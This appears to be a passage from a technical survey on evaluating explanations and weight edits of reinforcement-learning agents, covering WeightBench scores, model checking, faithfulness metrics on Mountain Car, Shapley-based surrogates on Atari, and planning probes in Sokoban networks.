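Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, compare several language models on 42 tasks, from control policies with 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. Their score multiplies four factors:

$$S=S^+\,e^{-\alpha D}\,(1-0.1\,u)\,(1-0.1\,e).$$

Here $S^+$ is the improvement on the task, $D$ the damage to other abilities, $u$ the share of the permitted edit used and $e$ the share of the permitted computation used, all between 0 and 1. With $\alpha\approx2.23$, a 10% drop in other abilities cuts the score by a fifth. The table gives the average scores for three of the five models.

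| Track | Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 0.671 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Fixing | 13 | 0.300 | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.491 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing from zero | 6 | 0.369 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing without data | 8 | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did much better at writing networks than at fixing them, as one would expect if they are strongest at compiling known programs. The comparison is rough because the fixing track includes language models, and no agent's repair of those came close to one fitted by gradient descent. GPT-6.1-sol also skipped four of its 13 tasks. The scores are lower bounds, since runs that the automatic audit flagged count as 0 until a person reviews them.

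For failing physics policies, Marasini and colleagues explicitly ask for an "override circuit", a new path that takes control away from the learned one. Kundu's Mountain Car edits would therefore count as full successes. The penalty for large edits lowers the score by at most 10%, even when an edit uses the whole allowance. A model can score high on such a task by writing a working override without understanding the fault.

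WeightBench does guard against another problem. A model that can run the edited network without limit may find a good edit by trial and error. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* also warns about this. Marasini and colleagues therefore record every run of a network and limit the number of runs for each task, allowing none for reading tasks. Kundu's repair test ruled out trial and error because Claude had one reply and no tools.

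### Checking every reachable state

A repair has to work, whatever it shows about understanding, and test episodes can miss rare failures. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, therefore checks written policies with a *model checker*. This program follows a policy through every state it can reach in a formal model of the task and computes the probability that the policy meets a stated requirement. A requirement might be that a robot has at least a 99% probability of reaching its goal without a collision.

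In Gross's tasks, the inputs are whole numbers, so a network can represent rules exactly. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ be $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For an input $f$ and a threshold $c$,

$$\mathrm{relu}(f-c+1)-\mathrm{relu}(f-c)$$

equals 1 if $f\ge c$ and 0 if not. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are two such switches, $\mathrm{relu}(g_1+g_2-1)$ is 1 only when both are on. A rule such as "if $f_1\ge3$ and $f_2\ge2$, take action $a$" therefore needs four units in the first layer and one in the second.

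Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote policies for three tasks in 18 runs. Every policy achieved the best possible probability before the models received any feedback. Four of the six policies written for a transporter with two jobs also completed three jobs with certainty, though neither model had seen that version.

Gross also set a harder requirement about keeping a reserve of fuel, and all six runs ended with a policy that met it. In one run, the language model first edited the weights so that the policy agreed more often with a set of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the edited policy no longer met the requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed this.

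Applying the method to Mountain Car would require dividing position and velocity into a finite number of cells. One failure in 1,024 episodes suggests that the starting positions from which Kundu's left-first edits fail span a band about 0.0002 wide. The cells in Bishop and colleagues' million-cell grid are about eight times as wide in position, so a model checker using that grid could pass those edits without ever tracing the near miss.

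## Testing whether an explanation is right

Surrogates, attributions and diagnoses from weights all produce claims about an agent. On Mountain Car, an evaluator can check most of these claims by running the simulator, but first has to decide what each claim is about.

### Decide what the explanation claims

Three questions about an explanation can have different answers, though people often merge them: whether it matches the agent, whether it matches the reference solution, and whether it helps anyone. "It pushes right in every state" describes Kundu's failing policy exactly, but a car driven that way never reaches the flag. "It pushes in the direction of motion, because that adds energy" describes a good way to drive, and the physics is sound, but it is false of Kundu's policy whenever the car rolls left.

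Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, copied a DQN agent for the standard task into decision trees. They write that the agent learned the optimal policy, but its average return was −154.05, about 58 steps slower than the reference solution. A tree that copied this agent perfectly would explain it faithfully and be just as slow, so a tree that reached the goal in 96 steps would be a better policy but a worse explanation of the agent.

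There is no single measure of whether an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. It traces the conflict to what the explanation is taken to claim, which comparisons test that claim, and how the results are combined. Anyone testing a Mountain Car surrogate therefore has to choose whether to compare actions or values, which states to compare them in, and whether to report the average or the worst case.

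### Measure agreement where the car goes

For an agent $\pi$, a surrogate $\hat\pi$ and a set of states $S$, agreement is the share of states in which both choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\bigl|\{s\in S:\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}\bigr|}{|S|}.$$

Dahlin and colleagues take $S$ to be a 100-by-100 grid over the whole plane of position and velocity, while Kundu uses visited states. Agreement can be higher on either set. In OpenMDAO's fastest drive from position −0.5, the car's speed never exceeds about 0.046, so the drive never reaches the speeds in about a third of the plane. A surrogate that was wrong throughout that third and right everywhere else would agree with the agent on 66% of the plane and 100% of the drive.

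If the surrogate were wrong only at speeds below 0.005, it would agree with the policy on 93% of the plane but only about 86% of the steps in the drive. The car spends about 14 of its 102 steps at these speeds because it is slow at the start and at each turn.

Another useful test set is the states that the surrogate visits when it drives the car. The velocity rule backs up to a position of about −1.17, whereas the fastest drive turns around near −0.93. If the rule is a surrogate for an agent that drives like the fastest drive, the agent's recordings contain no states between those two positions.

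A map of the states where an explanation disagrees with the agent is more informative than any of these percentages. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) fitted trees with nonlinear rules to a Mountain Car agent. The trees disagreed with the agent in about 8% of states, mostly where the car was on the left-hand side and rolling left.

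### Weigh each disagreement by its cost

Agreement counts every mismatch equally, though some matter far more than others. The cost of the surrogate's action in state $s$ is

$$c(s)=v^\pi(s)-q^\pi\bigl(s,\hat\pi(s)\bigr),$$

which is the number of steps lost if the surrogate makes one push and the agent then takes over again. For an agent that fixes one action per state, the cost is zero wherever the two agree. It is negative where the surrogate's push is the better one.

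These costs account for the whole difference in driving time. Suppose the surrogate drives from $s_0$ and reaches the flag in $T$ steps. Since $q^\pi(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))=-1+v^\pi(s_{t+1})$ and the value at the flag is 0, the sum collapses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[v^\pi(s_t)+1-v^\pi(s_{t+1})\bigr]=v^\pi(s_0)+T=v^\pi(s_0)-v^{\hat\pi}(s_0).$$

We can apply this to Kundu's best hand-constructed network, with the velocity rule as $\pi$ and the network as $\hat\pi$. The two agree on 95% of pushes and an average drive takes 103.7 steps, so they differ in about five pushes per drive. Those five pushes save 15.8 steps, or about 3 each.

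The median network is a more extreme case. It agrees with the rule 99% of the time, so it differs in about one push per drive, probably the first, and this difference saves 9.4 steps.

Kundu decided in advance to flag a network as possibly memorised if it matched a known controller in at least 90% of visited states. Both networks met this threshold, which is reasonable for detecting a memorised controller. But both also outperform the velocity rule, and the rule can't explain that improvement.

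Near the cliff in the value function, a single wrong push can reduce the return as much as about 20 ordinary mistakes. A judge should therefore list the most damaging disagreements as well as the average, and look at each one on the plot.

Dhebar and colleagues' results show that agreement can be very misleading on a harder task. They trained some trees on states as the agent encountered them and others on a set with about equal numbers of examples for each action.

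| Task | Training states | Agreement | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | as encountered | 91.2% | 99% |
| Mountain Car | balanced | 87.2% | 100% |
| LunarLander | as encountered | 81.7% | 48% |
| LunarLander | balanced | 71.5% | 93% |

On LunarLander, balancing lowered agreement by 10 percentage points but nearly doubled the completion rate. Balancing gives more weight to actions the agent seldom takes, some of which are presumably essential for landing. The Mountain Car trees differ by one percentage point in completion, which is within the noise. Completion is also a coarse measure on Mountain Car, since even the velocity rule completes every episode.

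### Compare values and let the surrogate drive

A surrogate that only outputs actions has no value estimates to compare with the agent's. Dahlin and colleagues get around this by starting both policies from the same $m$ states and comparing the returns they obtain:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\hat V_\pi(s_i)-\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s_i)\bigr)^2}.$$

They then divided by the surrogate's largest absolute value. On Mountain Car, they used a 20-by-20 grid of starting states. The error hardly changed with tree depth, and agreement predicted return better than the error did.

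Two choices may have made the measure less sensitive. The grid gives full weight to states that no normal drive reaches. The divisor also depends on the surrogate, so a surrogate can score better by failing. If its slowest drive takes 150 steps, its error is divided by 150, but if one drive runs out of time, the divisor rises to 200 and the same error comes out a quarter smaller. The division is unnecessary in Mountain Car, because an undiscounted error is already in steps.

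When an explanation includes its own value estimates, as a U-tree does, an evaluator can also compare them with the number of steps the agent takes. This tests something that comparing actions does not, since a surrogate can choose exactly the same actions as the agent and still predict the number of steps badly.

The surrogate's return is its average over test drives, which should start from the same positions as the original agent's. Ringer and Tokic's tree averaged one step worse than the agent it copied, with standard deviations of 10 to 11 steps. If each policy had its own set of 100 random starts, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 1.5 steps, more than the one-step gap. Using the same starts for both removes most of that noise.

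A test that lets the explanation drive the car should use the version that people will read. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained trees whose branches blend smoothly, then converted them into ordinary trees that test one input at each branch. The return fell only from 500 to 499.5 on CartPole, but it fell from 97.9 to −88 on LunarLander, so a reader of the converted LunarLander tree would be studying a policy that no longer lands well.

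A high return doesn't show that an explanation matches the agent's behavior. Dhebar and colleagues took the top four rules of a decision tree for LunarLander and retuned their constants to raise the return. This increased the tree's completion rate from 51% to 96%, compared with 94% for the agent. But the retuning didn't reward the tree for acting like the agent, so it may have improved the tree's control of the lander while making it a less accurate explanation of the agent.

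### Check attributions against policies that ignore an input

The velocity rule never uses position, so an attribution meant to show which inputs a policy uses should give position no credit. Whether a method can pass this test depends partly on what value it substitutes for an input it hides. The same test works on a trained network after every weight leading from the position input is set to 0, because the altered network can't use position, even if it drives the car badly.

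No policy that ignores velocity can reach the flag from the usual starting positions. If the push depends only on position, the engine removes on the return swing exactly the energy it added on the way out. The car therefore never builds up energy, and its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. This argument treats time as continuous, but it still gives strong reason to reject any attribution that assigns velocity no role in a successful agent's driving.

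Shanklin and colleagues discuss three general measures for attributions, including *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Let $s(x,v)$ be the agent's score for its chosen action given position $x$ and velocity $v$, and let $s(x)$ or $s(v)$ be the score when only that input is known. If velocity is the important input according to an explanation, comprehensiveness is the drop in score when velocity is hidden, $s(x,v)-s(x)$, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only velocity remains, $s(x,v)-s(v)$, and should be small.

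These two measures can't conflict when the choice is between naming position and naming velocity. Hiding velocity is the same as keeping only position, so both measures favour velocity exactly when $s(v)>s(x)$. Their agreement on Mountain Car is therefore no extra evidence, though they can conflict when there are more inputs.

The third measure, *infidelity*, can still conflict with them. It changes the inputs by a random amount $I$ and compares the change in score that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the actual change:

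$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(z)-s(z-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $z$ is the state and a lower result is better. Suppose the velocity rule is driving and the car is rolling right at 0.03. Small changes to the inputs never alter the push, so the actual change in score is always 0. An attribution that gives velocity a weight of 10 predicts changes that don't happen. One that gives velocity nothing and position a weight of 0.001 gets a better score, even though the rule ignores position. The remedy is to include changes large enough to reverse the car's direction.

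### Plant a fault

A researcher can test an explanation on an agent with a known fault by checking whether the explanation reveals it. Kundu's policy of always pushing right is an easy case, since one recorded drive shows the fault. For a harder case, the researcher can take a good policy and overwrite its actions in a small region, such as the states where it brakes on the left-hand slope. The explanation should identify that region, and the researcher can measure how much of the region is marked and how many states outside it are marked by mistake.

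The unaltered policy should go through the same procedure as a control. If the method reports a fault there too, its report on the altered policy is not evidence that it detected the fault. An untrained network is another useful control, as it was in Kundu's weight-reading tests.

Researchers have built similar tests for people. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted agent and a random agent in a small grid world, and asked participants to judge summaries of their behaviour. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people which of four known goals a game-playing agent was pursuing. A Mountain Car version could use one agent that tries to reach the flag quickly, one that tries to move right at every step, and one that tries to save fuel. Someone who understands an explanation should be able to match it to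 the right agent.

### Change the engine or the slope

Changing the task distinguishes an explanation of the agent from an explanation of the problem. By the energy equations, a 20% stronger engine lets a car at rest on the left-hand slope reach the flag by pushing right from about −0.77 instead of −0.85. A car crossing the valley floor then needs a speed of about 0.032 instead of 0.037. Weakening gravity by a sixth also moves the −0.85 threshold to about −0.77, because the positions depend only on the ratio of engine force to gravity.

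An agent trained from scratch on the stronger engine should back up less. The old agent can't make this adjustment because the engine's strength isn't one of its inputs, so it still chooses the same action at any given position and velocity. This rules out the explanation that the agent works out whether it has enough energy to reach the flag, because it would then switch direction at different positions and velocities with the stronger engine. The result is consistent with the explanation that the agent switches direction at positions and velocities that suited the original engine.

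Weakening the engine tests whether an explanation accounts for the limit on the car's energy. Below about 27% of the standard force, the car can't reach the goal, even with the 200-step cut-off removed. A steady push to the right falls short even from rest at the left wall, and the car can't start its final run with more energy than that because the wall stops it. An explanation such as "it keeps swinging until it has enough energy" needs to include this limit, because it otherwise implies that any engine would succeed given enough time.

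### Repeat the training

Dahlin and colleagues cite an older set of criteria for extracted rules as the closest to their own measures. One of these criteria is *consistency*, meaning that the rules stay stable when the network is retrained. Dahlin and colleagues don't measure consistency, and it needs to be applied carefully, because two training runs may produce one agent that first pushes left and another that first pushes right. Faithful explanations of the two agents should then differ, so a method that returns the same rules for both has missed the difference.

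A fairer test is to train several agents with different random seeds, measure how often each pair of agents agrees and how often their explanations agree, and check whether the most different agents also have the most different explanations. Refitting the surrogate several times to one unchanged agent shows how much variation comes from the explanation method.

### Measure size, but don't mistake it for understanding

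Size is usually measured by counting leaves, rules or parameters. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, building on a benchmark that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues proposed in 2025. The benchmark distils policies into programs and measures readability through proxies such as size, without human subjects. According to Ringer and Tokic, it treats trees and neural networks as equally valid policies and so can compare them directly. Ringer and Tokic study only trees, recording how the return changes as each tree shrinks. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only user studies can settle whether leaf counts track human understanding.

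The reported size of a tree can be wrong. Dahlin and colleagues define the size of an ordinary tree as twice its number of questions, because each question has one number for the input and one for the threshold. A tree of depth 7 has at most 127 questions, so its size can't exceed 254, but they report 330. They may have counted the leaves as well. Their blended tree of depth 5 has 190 numbers, so which tree looks simpler could depend on how the numbers are counted.

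A small explanation can also be hard to use. One of Dhebar and colleagues' Mountain Car trees has only two rules and reached the flag in 99.8% of episodes. Its first rule is to push left unless

$$\left|0.96-\frac{0.63}{\hat x^2}+\frac{0.28}{\hat v}-0.22\,\hat x\hat v\right|\le0.36,$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat v$ are rescaled position and velocity. It scores well on a count of rules, but few people could use it to predict a push without a calculator.

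### Ask people to predict the agent

The most direct measure of whether an explanation helps is the share of an agent's actions that people predict correctly. In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw 10 states, each with the agent's action and an explanation. They then predicted the agent's action in 10 states without explanations, which tested what they had learned.

Silva and colleagues tested whether people can follow a policy that they have in front of them. They gave 15 participants three CartPole policies, in the form of a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network, and asked what each policy would do in five states. Participants rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and worked through them faster. Both differences were statistically significant.

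The network's weights had already been reduced to two values so that people could do the arithmetic. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. The study supports the claim that trees and lists help people work out an action by hand. Its main results are ratings and times, so it doesn't establish that readers understood why the policy works.

People's ratings of an explanation don't always match how well it helps them predict the agent. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* compared trees, programs and two kinds of text. People found the text more usable but predicted the agent better with a tree. More explanation doesn't always improve predictions either. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020),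 people who received two explanations together sometimes predicted the next action worse than every other group.

A study also needs a comparison without the explanation. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants predicted the actions of a car on a highway, then did the same tasks again with an explanation. This shows how much each person improved, but some of the improvement could come from practice. A control group that repeats the tasks without an explanation would show the effect of practice alone.

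There appears to be no published user study on Mountain Car itself. Anyone who runs one will have to choose the test states carefully, because people can guess the velocity rule from everyday experience. That guess alone would match the action of Kundu's best network 95% of the time. If each participant saw 10 states chosen at random from those the agent visited, about 60% of participants would see none where the network departs from the rule. The test should therefore include many states where the agent brakes, along with pairs of states on opposite sides of the cliff.

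## What carries over to larger agents

Mountain Car has two named inputs, known rules of motion and a solution that is easy to compute. Larger tasks lack some or all of these, and an explanation method stops working when a task lacks one that it needs.

### What Mountain Car leaves out

| Missing from Mountain Car | Explanations that depend on its absence |
|---|---|
| Many inputs | plots of the whole policy, grids of states, exact Shapley values |
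| Features that the network has to learn | formulas, trees and attributions whose variables have names |
| Memory | surrogates that choose an action from the current observation alone |
| Planning over alternatives | rules that describe the action but not how the agent arrived at it |
| Other agents | value estimates that one run of the simulator can check |
| A task whose answer is unknown | comparisons with a reference solution |

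An agent with memory may act differently the second time it sees the same screen. Suppose it walks in a circle back to where it started, then sets off in a new direction. A decision tree fitted to single screens has to assign one action to that starting screen, so it either skips the circle or repeats it forever.

With other agents present, the return from a state depends on what they do. An estimate of −70 can be right or wrong only for a particular set of opponents. The noughts-and-crosses positions in the Shapley example were all worth 0 only because the opponent was perfect. Against a careless opponent, the values differ from position to position, so the credits for a predicted return change even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

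If nobody knows the solution to a task, observers can still compare an explanation with the agent, but they cannot tell whether the behavior it describes is a mistake or a discovery. In Mountain Car, an observer without the reference solution might well report a good agent's braking as a fault.

### Shapley values with more inputs

The number of subsets in an exact Shapley calculation doubles with each added input, from 4 in Mountain Car to 256 in LunarLander and about 69 billion in a task with 36 inputs. Atari agents usually see four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, for which the number of subsets has about 8,500 digits. For each subset, the calculation also averages over all visited states that match the current one on the inputs in that subset.

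Beechey and Şimşek replace both parts of the calculation with trained networks. The first predicts the agent's action probability when some inputs are hidden. A special value marks each hidden input, and the network is trained to minimize squared error. Many states look identical once some inputs are hidden, so the best prediction is the average probability over those states, which is the $f(C)$ of the conditional method. The special value would make the agent's own network unreliable, but this network is trained to handle it.

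The second network outputs a credit $\hat\phi_i$ for each input. Training draws random subsets $C$, weighted to match Shapley's formula, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(C)-f(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The credits may still miss the required total, so a final correction divides the remainder equally among the $n$ inputs:

$$\phi_i\approx\hat\phi_i+\frac1n\Bigl(f(F)-f(\varnothing)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

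After training, the second network produces an explanation in one pass, but the credits are now estimates. Errors in the first network also carry over into the second.

Beechey and Şimşek measured the errors on a small version of Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code from clues. This version has 8 inputs and 53 states, few enough to compute exact values for comparison, and every mean squared error was below 0.01. For a probability, that limit allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would be large next to credits such as the 0.25 and 0.15 in the velocity-rule example, though the actual errors may be much smaller.

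They then trained the networks on versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates to settle and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. But a network can settle on wrong values, and nobody can compute the right ones at this size. In a separate test on grids, Beechey and Şimşek found that the number of updates needed to reach a fixed loss rose with the number of states.

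An explanation from the 36-input game shows why the lack of exact values matters. The code has four letters, each A, B or C. The agent's second, third and fourth guesses establish that the code contains three Cs and a B, with the B in third or fourth place. The agent then guesses CCCB. The explanation gives the first guess neutral credit, which fits Beechey and Şimşek's description of that guess as redundant by this point.

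The first guess does add information, however. The guess was AACA, and the clue was one letter in the right place and none in the wrong place. The code has no A, so the correct letter must be the C in third place, which puts the B in fourth. Without that clue, CCBC would be just as likely. The neutral credit could mean that the agent ignored the clue and guessed correctly by luck, that the clue can already be inferred from its later guesses, or that the approximation is wrong. An exact calculation would at least show whether the approximation is wrong.

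A faster variant drops the first network. At each update, it picks one random state that matches the current one on the known inputs and uses the agent's action probability in that state. On the small game, this halved the total training time and gave more accurate credits. The variant depends on finding matching states, which is easy among 53 states but practically impossible among images.

### SILVER on Atari games

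Atari games are difficult for SILVER, the method that turns Shapley values into a readable rule, because the inputs are pixels and there are more than two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, handle the pixels by training agents whose image network compresses the screen into 16 numbers. They then compute Shapley values for these numbers instead of the pixels.

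On Mountain Car with two actions, a boundary point between the two clusters of Shapley vectors lies between the actions left and right. With nine actions and nine clusters, a state equally far from two clusters may be closest to a third, so being midway between two clusters doesn't determine which action the agent takes there. Qian and Zhao therefore look up what the agent does in each boundary state and use that action as the label.

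With one point per pair of actions, the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man give 36 points and the 18 actions of RoadRunner, a chase game, give 153. The surrogates (decision trees and two kinds of regression) learn only from these points, although Qian and Zhao recorded 1,000 episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, one surrogate of a PPO agent matched 82.9% of its actions but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree scored higher than a DQN agent but matched only 54.7% of the agent's actions, so it explains the agent's behavior poorly even though it may play well.

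In ReShap, the later version without boundary points, Qian and colleagues compare decision trees with logistic and linear regression as surrogates for the agent. Logistic regression gives each action a score and a probability, while linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds the result. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
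|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each chose the same action in every recorded state (173,506 states in Ms. Pac-Man and 278,159 in RoadRunner), so any surrogate would copy them perfectly. The DQN agent's own return on LunarLander was probably small, given the extreme percentages, and this makes the ratios hard to interpret. The surrogate tree matched 78.0% of that agent's actions, compared with 73.0% for logistic regression, but earned less than a quarter of logistic regression's return.

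The trees did well on the Atari games, but fitting them to the agent's recorded actions is ordinary behavioural cloning and doesn't use Shapley values.

### Reading a rule over 16 learned features

For the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, linear regression produced the rule

$$\begin{aligned}f={}&5.68+0.764x_1+0.557x_2-0.170x_4-0.419x_6+0.105x_7+0.190x_9\\&+0.059x_{10}+0.065x_{11}-0.892x_{12}+0.272x_{13}-0.618x_{15}+0.266x_{16}.\end{aligned}$$

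Anyone can apply the formula. In one published example, four features are above zero and the sum is 6.76, which rounds to action 7. The largest positive term, 3.41, comes from $x_{13}$, but nobody knows what $x_{13}$ measures. It might respond to a nearby ghost, a corner of the maze or some unnamed mixture. Qian and colleagues list this lack of meaning as a limitation and suggest using vision-language models to assign meanings to the features, though each proposed meaning would need to be tested.

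The rule also leaves out most of the network. It replaces only the part after the 16 features, and computing those features still requires the agent's own image network. In Mountain Car, the corresponding rule takes position and velocity as inputs, so it leaves out no part of the network.

The second fault is unrelated to images. The rule follows the order of the action numbers, which means nothing in the game. In the usual numbering of Ms. Pac-Man's actions, 6 is up-left, 7 is down-right and 8 is down-left, and the rule moves through them in that order as $x_{13}$ grows.

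LunarLander separates the two faults because its eight inputs have names. The linear rule for its PPO agent includes the terms

$$1.81-0.575\,y-2.69\,v_y,$$

where $y$ is height and $v_y$ is vertical speed, negative when the craft is falling. Action 2 fires the main engine and action 3 the right-hand engine. For an upright craft directly above the pad, at height 0.3 and falling at 0.25, the rule gives 2.31, so it fires the main engine. If the craft falls at 0.5, the rule gives 2.98 and fires the side engine, just when the craft most needs to brake. Every term in this rule is readable, and the reader can see that it is a bad one. With the Ms. Pac-Man rule, a reader would have no way of noticing.

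The tree for the same LunarLander agent is much better. It first tests whether the craft is falling faster than 0.05, then how fast it is rotating, and on one branch it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1. These tests make sense because the simulator supplies the quantities they use. The Ms. Pac-Man tree tests whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81, which is hard to interpret without knowing what feature 13 represents.

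Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 participants, after a similar one by Qian and Zhao with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Participants saw a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four sets of feature values, worked out the tree's action for each set, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. In one question, feature 2 is 6,187.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 12 is 6,892.5. These values fit Qian and Zhao's earlier tree, which tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 at most 2,305 and feature 2 at most 6,695. All three conditions hold, so the tree outputs action 7.

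A participant can get this right without knowing that the game has ghosts. The task tests whether people can follow a tree, as Silva and colleagues tested with CartPole, and offers little evidence that they understand the agent. The study also seems to have used the older tree, because the one Qian and colleagues publish for this agent begins with feature 13, which doesn't appear in the questions.

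### Saliency maps

Another way to explain an agent that takes images as input is a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. On Mountain Car, such a map would be just two numbers, one for position and one for velocity. When the map is a picture of a game screen, people readily invent explanations to fit it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They then tested three types of map on Atari games by using the explanations to predict how the agent would act if the game changed. For example, if a map highlights the score display, a researcher might conclude that the agent plays more cautiously when it is ahead. To test this, the researcher can change only the displayed score and see whether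 the agent plays differently. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behavior.

Mountain Car can reveal part of this problem, as it did when the conditional Shapley method attributed the velocity rule's pushes to position. An Atari explanation depends on two further inferences, from a patch of pixels to an object and from the object to a reason for acting. Mountain Car's inputs are already the quantities that matter, so a researcher who works only on that task never has to justify the first inference.

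### Plans inside Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network carries these numbers from one move to the next and updates them three times before each move.

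The network behaves as if it plans ahead. For instance, it solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps first. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. They trained the probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe also had a "never" class.

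The probes received only the 32 numbers for one square and had just 160 parameters, so they could do little to solve the puzzle themselves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the board instead of the network's numbers, and these did far worse. Combined across the board, the predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets. When the agent was forced to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan.

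A probe can find information that the network stores but doesn't use. To test whether the agent uses the information, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probes' "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. They used random vectors of similar size as a control.

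| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and results varied widely between random sets, so a success rate of 56% would have been hard to interpret without this comparison. The evidence for boxes is strongest in the third layer.

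*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute, and training encourages this. An attribution could divide the credit for each of those steps among the squares of the board, but it wouldn't show that the pacing gives the network time to compute. A typical Mountain Car network has no memory, so extra steps don't help it decide.

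Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went from locating the plan to working out how the network builds it. The three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each a grid with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and identified 59 that store paths. For instance, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. They labelled 16 of the other 37 channels and could not interpret the remaining 21.

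To test the labels, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37 regardless of what they store, so the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which still caused a drop of 41.3%.

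Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing with probes in 82.5%. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think the probes do worse because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Because each channel has a direct meaning, it is possible to read the weights that connect them:

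1. The first weights mark short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these segments by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths from a box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both competing paths stayed active. They also used the account to extend the network to larger puzzles. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starts.

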